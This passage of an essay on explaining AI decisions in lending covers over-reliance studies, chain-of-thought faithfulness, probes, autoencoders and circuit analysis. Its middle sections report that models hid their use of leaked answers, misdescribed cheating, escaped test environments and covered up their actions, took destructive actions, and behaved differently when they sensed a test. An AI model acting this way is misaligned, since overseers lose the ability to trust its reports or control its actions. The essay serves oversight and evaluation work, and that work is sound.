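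The average also includes some clear successes. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a medical experiment with 50 images in which explanations significantly improved balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on each class of case. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and speed. Balanced accuracy is a good measure because someone who gives the same answer every time scores only 50%, however common that answer is.

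Guo and colleagues examined how much people's accuracy could have improved in two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether reviews were positive. Making good use of the information in the texts could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, over what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped.

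Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026) re-analysed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggest that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and only ten studies included a condition in which participants found out the right answers. Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both, it performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

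This doesn't contradict Haag's small positive average, because an explanation can make people slightly better at using an AI and still leave them worse than the AI by itself. The evidence on feedback is only a correlation, since none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback. Only 24 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations.

If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a difficult setting because an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The lender could train officers on old loans with known outcomes, revealing the result after each decision. That would teach them when to trust the ensemble about people like the lender's past borrowers, but not about the people the lender has always turned away.

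### Over-reliance

Explanations can also make people trust a model when they shouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024), 1,200 people identified species in pictures. They were more accurate and more certain with an AI's help, but when they saw explanations they copied its predictions more often, including the wrong ones. They did not do significantly better after the help was removed, so the explanations had apparently taught them little.

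Written explanations may be especially risky. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, from the trade publication iStart, describes an experiment in which evaluators chose which ideas should advance. Written explanations made them more likely to follow the AI's advice, particularly when it advised rejection, so they turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. A loan officer who reads a fluent account of why an applicant is risky could likewise reject someone who should be approved.

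Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose officers review 100 refusals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong:

| | Right refusals upheld | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90 |
| With explanations | 89 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 91 |

The explanations have raised accuracy by one point, but officers now catch only two wrong refusals instead of five. Anyone who relied on the total would approve a change that weakens officers' ability to override bad outputs, which is largely what Article 14 of the AI Act is about. The lender should report each column separately. Because it doesn't know which past refusals were mistakes, it would have to plant some, for instance by recording a payment as missed in a copy of a file whose bank statements show that the applicant paid.

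Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Removing explanations altogether may not help, because people who distrust a good model will ignore correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* therefore proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low.

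According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, most remedies either encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves or help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The lender could try the first approach by making officers record their own judgement before they see the ensemble's decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar, though it still needs testing. Training with feedback on old loans is an example of the second approach.

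### Where the levels of evidence agree and clash

Small models are easier to work with, according to both proxies and simple tests with people. People predicted the two-feature apartment model better when they could see its weights, and they used short rule sets faster than long ones. Proxies and tests give different results for other properties, such as visible weights. Seeing the weights made the eight-feature model harder to predict, even though many people would take visible weights as a sign of interpretability.

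Simple tests and decision tests can give conflicting results. The people who were best at predicting the apartment model's output were among the worst at correcting its biggest mistake. Haag's review doesn't show how common this is, because it left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output. The lender should therefore treat a good forward-simulation result as evidence that officers can predict the ensemble's output, and test separately whether they can catch its errors.

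Even most tests of decisions fall somewhat short of Doshi-Velez and Kim's first level, which tests real users on the real task. People paid a few dollars to price apartments online don't risk their savings as a buyer would. A lender that gets a good result from volunteers should repeat the test on a small scale with its own officers, working on its own files at their normal speed.

### Signs that a test was too easy

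An auditor who reads the lender's report of a successful test should look for these signs:

- Someone who always gave the commonest answer would have passed, or come close.
- The explanation revealed the answer. If it begins "The main reason for refusal was", nobody needs to understand the model to predict a refusal.
- The comparison group, which had no explanation, did almost as well.
- Nearly everyone got full marks on every version, so the test could not have shown which version was clearer.
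- The questions repeated cases from the training course, which people can answer from memory.
- All the cases were ordinary. In the apartment experiments, visible weights looked harmless until the apartment with three bathrooms appeared.
- The model was right every time, so people who simply copied it got a perfect score.
- The lender excluded many participants for failing practice questions, or chose the exclusions after seeing the results.
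- Officers had unlimited time, though in their job they have two minutes.

The lender can find several of these faults before the main test by giving the questions to a few people who have never seen the model or its explanations. If they reach the pass mark, the questions need to be harder.

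## Meeting the requirement for large language models

Suppose the lender now wants a large language model to read each applicant's bank statements and letters and recommend whether to lend. The model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train further to follow instructions. The lender can still test whether its officers catch bad recommendations, because that test doesn't depend on how the model works, but explaining a recommendation is much harder.

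### Why nobody can read one

To produce one token, a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to do this for a model that uses 100 billion parameters. The same person would need about eight years per token for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters that researchers still study because it is small. These models are therefore not simulatable under any reasonable choice of reader or time limit.

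Large language models also fail decomposability. Their input tokens have plain meanings, but their parameters do not, unlike the thresholds in the lender's ensemble, which at least made sense individually. A single unit inside the network often responds to several unrelated things.

People who want to understand a language model therefore rely on something simpler than the model. They can read the reasoning it writes, or use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a neural network's computations from its components. Neither is guaranteed to be faithful to what the model computes, so the lender has to ask how anyone checked the explanation.

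### The reasoning a model writes

Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The lender can keep this text with the application, and an officer can read it without knowing machine learning.

The written reasoning plays a part in producing the answer, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But the network also performs billions of operations per token that never appear in the text, so the reasoning can omit whatever determined the answer. A tester can look for omissions by changing one fact. If changing only the applicant's address changes the recommendation, but the reasoning mentions only debt both times, the reasoning is not a faithful account. A tester can also rewrite the reasoning halfway through. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably had little influence on it.

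Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on testing published at the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a test of this general kind. The two are one model with two levels of safeguards. Testers set coding tasks whose solutions were in the files, for instance in a newer version of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. The test examined the final message rather than the reasoning, but the final message is what a loan officer or applicant would normally see.

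A quick outside test of the next model, Fable 5.2, found false accounts as well as omissions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model sometimes cheated on a task and then said its solution used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grading.

Anthropic also scores models for "unfaithful thinking", and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5. The score measures whether the reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only the output. It would miss cases where the reasoning and output agree but both leave out the real cause, which is what the lender should worry about. Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic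 takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Asking the model afterwards why it recommended a refusal is no safer. Researchers test whether models can report on their own internal states by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. They then ask the model whether anything is unusual. Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection* and calls the results "fairly messy", because other factors can explain much of the apparent success.

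Written reasoning is still worth reading because it sometimes exposes a problem. When Anthropic's testers used instructions to push Mythos 5.1 into asserting that the moon landing was faked, its reasoning described the claim as false and low in harm, and the model asserted it anyway. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini that treated a test scenario as a puzzle whose solution was blackmail. An investigator can follow up passages like these. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence, and the lender should not present it in a refusal letter as the reason for the decision.

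### Reading the internal state

A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, that predicts some fact from a network's activations. The lender could run the language model on 2,000 applications, half of them from recent immigrants, and record the activations each time. It would then train a probe on most of these records and test it on the rest. If the probe picks out the immigrants' applications, the activations contain that information, but it may not affect the recommendation. To find out, someone has to suppress the pattern the probe found and see whether the recommendations change. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic has used this method to study patterns that indicate the model is being tested.

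Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders can find features that researchers did not think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers then name each feature, usually after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features with names such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These names are interpretations, and a feature called "avoiding suspicion" might also respond to detective novels. Researchers therefore calculate how strongly a feature affects the output, and can turn it up or down to confirm the effect.

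*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that produces sentences instead of a list of features. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The descriptions sometimes reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context indicates it. A lender that saw an applicant's gender in the descriptions would have a reason to test for discrimination.

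Training does not directly reward readouts for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts became more informative during training in all three models they examined, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. The lender would also need to check its readouts with independent methods, since a readout could contain a false detail and still be good enough to rebuild the activation.

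### What laboratories found before release

In February 2026 Anthropic described its use of learned features and similar methods to audit Claude Opus 4.6 as an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their readouts also helped in that audit by revealing cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without any mention of this in its text.

Later audits used interpretability to look for the causes of bad behaviour. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes broken out of their test environments and covered up their actions. According to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic found that internal patterns for positive emotions made the model more impulsive, while patterns for negative emotions made it more cautious. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit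 of a user's goals while internally representing those actions as transgressive. This finding helps a developer choose a remedy, because clearer instructions might have been enough if the model had lacked the information that an action was forbidden.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based AI investigator access to the readouts. The investigator searched transcripts that monitoring had already flagged for places where the readouts differed from the model's text or went beyond its behaviour. Claude grouped the findings into ten patterns, which people then reviewed. In one pattern, the readouts suggested that the model had settled on a harmful action before it wrote a long passage about whether to take it. In another, the model left out a caveat that its internal state marked as important. In a third, its internal state represented the user as having approved an action when nobody had.

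Anthropic did not consider any of the ten patterns a sign of significant misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and monitoring had flagged them as concerning, so the exercise cannot show how common the patterns are in the released model. Versions of Claude also did most of the searching and sorting, and might all miss the same things. Still, the first pattern should worry any lender that relies on a model's written reasoning, because the model could reach a decision first and then write a careful-looking discussion of the applicant's merits.

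Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, showed the most signs of treating audits as tests. It was released on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An AI judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 means that the readouts connect treating the audit as a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, treating audits as tests changes the model's behaviour.

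The effect may be large. When peralice added a line to a task stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and comes from a single environment. The effect can also go the other way. Gravity7 reports that Google DeepMind researchers saw Gemini take more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. The lender should therefore make its test applications look exactly like real ones and mix them in with the day's work, because otherwise it may only measure how the model behaves in tests.

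It is harder to say which decisions these findings changed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and it lists undetected test awareness as a limitation. In September Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than the readouts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that such ratings ultimately rest on impressions, though they usually lead to good decisions. Interpretability seems to be one source of those impressions. As with SHAP, a developer can treat an uncertain readout as a lead to check.

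### When two analysts study the same model

Someone reading a statement in a regulator's file may rely on it without running any tests, so the statement is worth little if a second competent analyst would have written something else. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether statements based on circuits meet that standard.

A circuit is a small subnetwork said to produce a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph in which edges connect its components. They estimate how much the output would change if they ablated each edge, which means replacing its signal with something uninformative, such as the signal from an altered prompt. They keep the edges with the largest effects, then ablate everything else and check whether the circuit can still do the task.

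Mahale used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, and a task that researchers have studied closely. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". An analyst looking for the circuit behind this has to make several choices, and Mahale took every option from a published implementation:

- seven objectives for deciding which edges matter
- seven kinds of ablation
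- four ways of altering the prompts
- four metrics for judging a circuit
- three thresholds that determine its size
- two versions of the prompts
- five random samples of prompts.

Two kinds of ablation do not use altered prompts, so there are 22 combinations of ablation and alteration, and 18,480 complete sets of choices, or specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the sort a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. Each statement gave the part of the network mainly responsible (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

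The statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two analysts using the same model and software could therefore easily file contradictory accounts, and both could cite published work to support their settings.

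Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is fit to file. The statement passes if π* ≥ 1 − α, where π* is the share of specifications that produce the most common statement and α is the disagreement that a regulator will tolerate. With a tolerance of 10%, at least 90% of the specifications must agree. The measured share was 41.1%, which is too low even with a tolerance of 20%, which would require 80%. A much vaguer statement for people affected by a decision also failed, with a share of 72.9%, although it had only two possible versions.

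Before running the experiment, Mahale had fixed the analysis plan and set a limit of 20% for the share of pairs that could differ. Several controls tested whether one choice was responsible for the disagreement:

| What Mahale held constant | Pairs of statements that differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
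| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes, but even among circuits of equal size, more than a quarter of pairs differed on which layers were responsible. For random subnetworks of equal size, the figure was 42.3%, so the circuits do contain real information about the model.

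In Mahale's experiment, the circuits in a typical pair shared only 4% of their combined edges. This alone does not show that the analysts had found different mechanisms, because earlier researchers had found circuits with different structures that performed the same computation. But the circuits also behaved differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.015.

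The 73.2% may overstate how often careful analysts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits of only ten edges. Accuracy rose with circuit size from about 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would score 50%. An experienced analyst would probably not submit a circuit that hardly does the task. Rejecting such circuits would not solve the problem, however, because statements still differed in 57% of pairs among circuits with 2,000 edges. The 73.2% also gives some metrics far more weight than others, because one lost 13 of 3,960 specifications and another lost 3,083.

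The filing rule also has a weakness, because it tests for agreement rather than accuracy. All the circuits with 10,000 edges produced the same statement, so they would pass with a perfect score. But random subnetworks of that size also all produced a single statement, so agreement shows nothing about the model. A regulator that adopts the rule should also require the provider to show that random circuits would fail.

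Mahale studied one small model and one task, and does not claim that the result holds for larger models. Larger models give analysts more layers and components to disagree about, but the analysts may still agree. Mahale has planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, another small model with a different design, and published in advance what would count as a failure to replicate. The repeat study had not yet been run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

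### Standard settings and partial understanding

One response is to prescribe the settings. The table shows that prescribing any single one would not be enough, and it would be easy to choose the wrong one. The kind of ablation and the way of altering the prompts together account for most of the variation in circuit size, yet standardising ablation leaves 70.1% of pairs in disagreement. If a standard fixed every setting, two analysts would agree whether or not the settings were good. Such a standard would still usefully prevent a provider from trying hundreds of specifications and filing the most flattering result, but someone would first have to show that its settings find the mechanism that matters.

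Another response is that people can act on an incomplete explanation. Orgad and colleagues point out that a partial insight can rule out a hypothesis or suggest a repair. In one medical example, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to test whether its clinical predictions rely too heavily on a patient's demographic details. A hospital that finds such a dependence can correct it and measure the result without knowing the full circuit. In another example, engineers training robots identified which demonstrations harmed performance, and matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the data. Other researchers use a model's internal state to estimate when its answer is probably wrong, so that a person can take over.

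In all these cases, people can measure the result of the action. Two engineers may disagree about why a repair works and still agree that errors have fallen. An authority that receives only an explanation in an Annex IV file has no such result to check. Orgad and colleagues accept this difference. They want explanations in high-stakes settings to stay stable under small changes, and they describe the problem of verifying for regulators that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as "largely unsolved", even when its parameters are public.

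Their main examples come from fields such as medicine, robotics and chess, so a lender would have to show that the methods work on credit applications. It could start with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality. If the recommendations differ, it could copy activations between the two runs to find where the difference arises, repair the model, and test new pairs to see whether the gap has closed.

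An organization may be unable to use most interpretability methods because they need a model's parameters and activations, which many developers keep secret. A lender that pays to use such a model over the internet can read its written reasoning and rerun the model with changed facts, but cannot build a probe or look for a circuit. For that, the lender would need a model with published parameters, or a provider willing to run the analysis and share the results.

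### Which duties the evidence can support

The evidence is most useful to technical readers who can test it further:

| Duty | Reader | What can help now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing severe risks before release | The developer's safety staff and regulators | Features and readouts, confirmed by changing the internal state and by tests of behaviour | Proof that the model hides nothing dangerous |
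| AI Act, Annex IV, 2(b) | Authorities and certifying bodies | A description of the design, data and training | Circuit statements that a second analyst would reproduce |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and their overseers | Tested warnings that an output is likely to be wrong | Evidence that staff respond to them correctly |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), and AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | The facts used, and the results of changing them | A faithful account of why the model weighed them as it did |

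The first row concerns companies that develop the most powerful models. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework that covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier models. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic and design choices, so a provider does not have to mention circuits. A provider that includes one should state how many defensible specifications agree with it.

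The applicant is the hardest reader to satisfy. Orgad and colleagues consider findings such as "Layers 7 and 9 interact" too obscure even for a developer fixing a fault, and a language model's written reasoning may not describe the procedure it actually applied. The lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the model only to extract from the documents the three facts that the points score needs, and letting the score make the decision. The refusal letter would then be as exact as before. Orgad and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medicine, where GPT-4 and a set of written rules together extract clinical data, and radiologists can audit the result.

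The language model could still make errors, such as mistaking a cancelled standing order for a missed payment. The lender should measure the model's error rate on files that staff have checked by hand. It should also list each extracted fact in the letter, along with the document it came from, so that applicants can recognise a wrong entry without knowing how the model read the page.

If the lender insists on letting the language model recommend the decision, it can still rerun an application with one fact changed. It should run each version many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the missed payment on file and in 4 of 20 without it. The lender can then truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment made refusal much more likely. It should also explain why it relied on a single run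 for the decision, when the model would approve the same application in one run out of 20.
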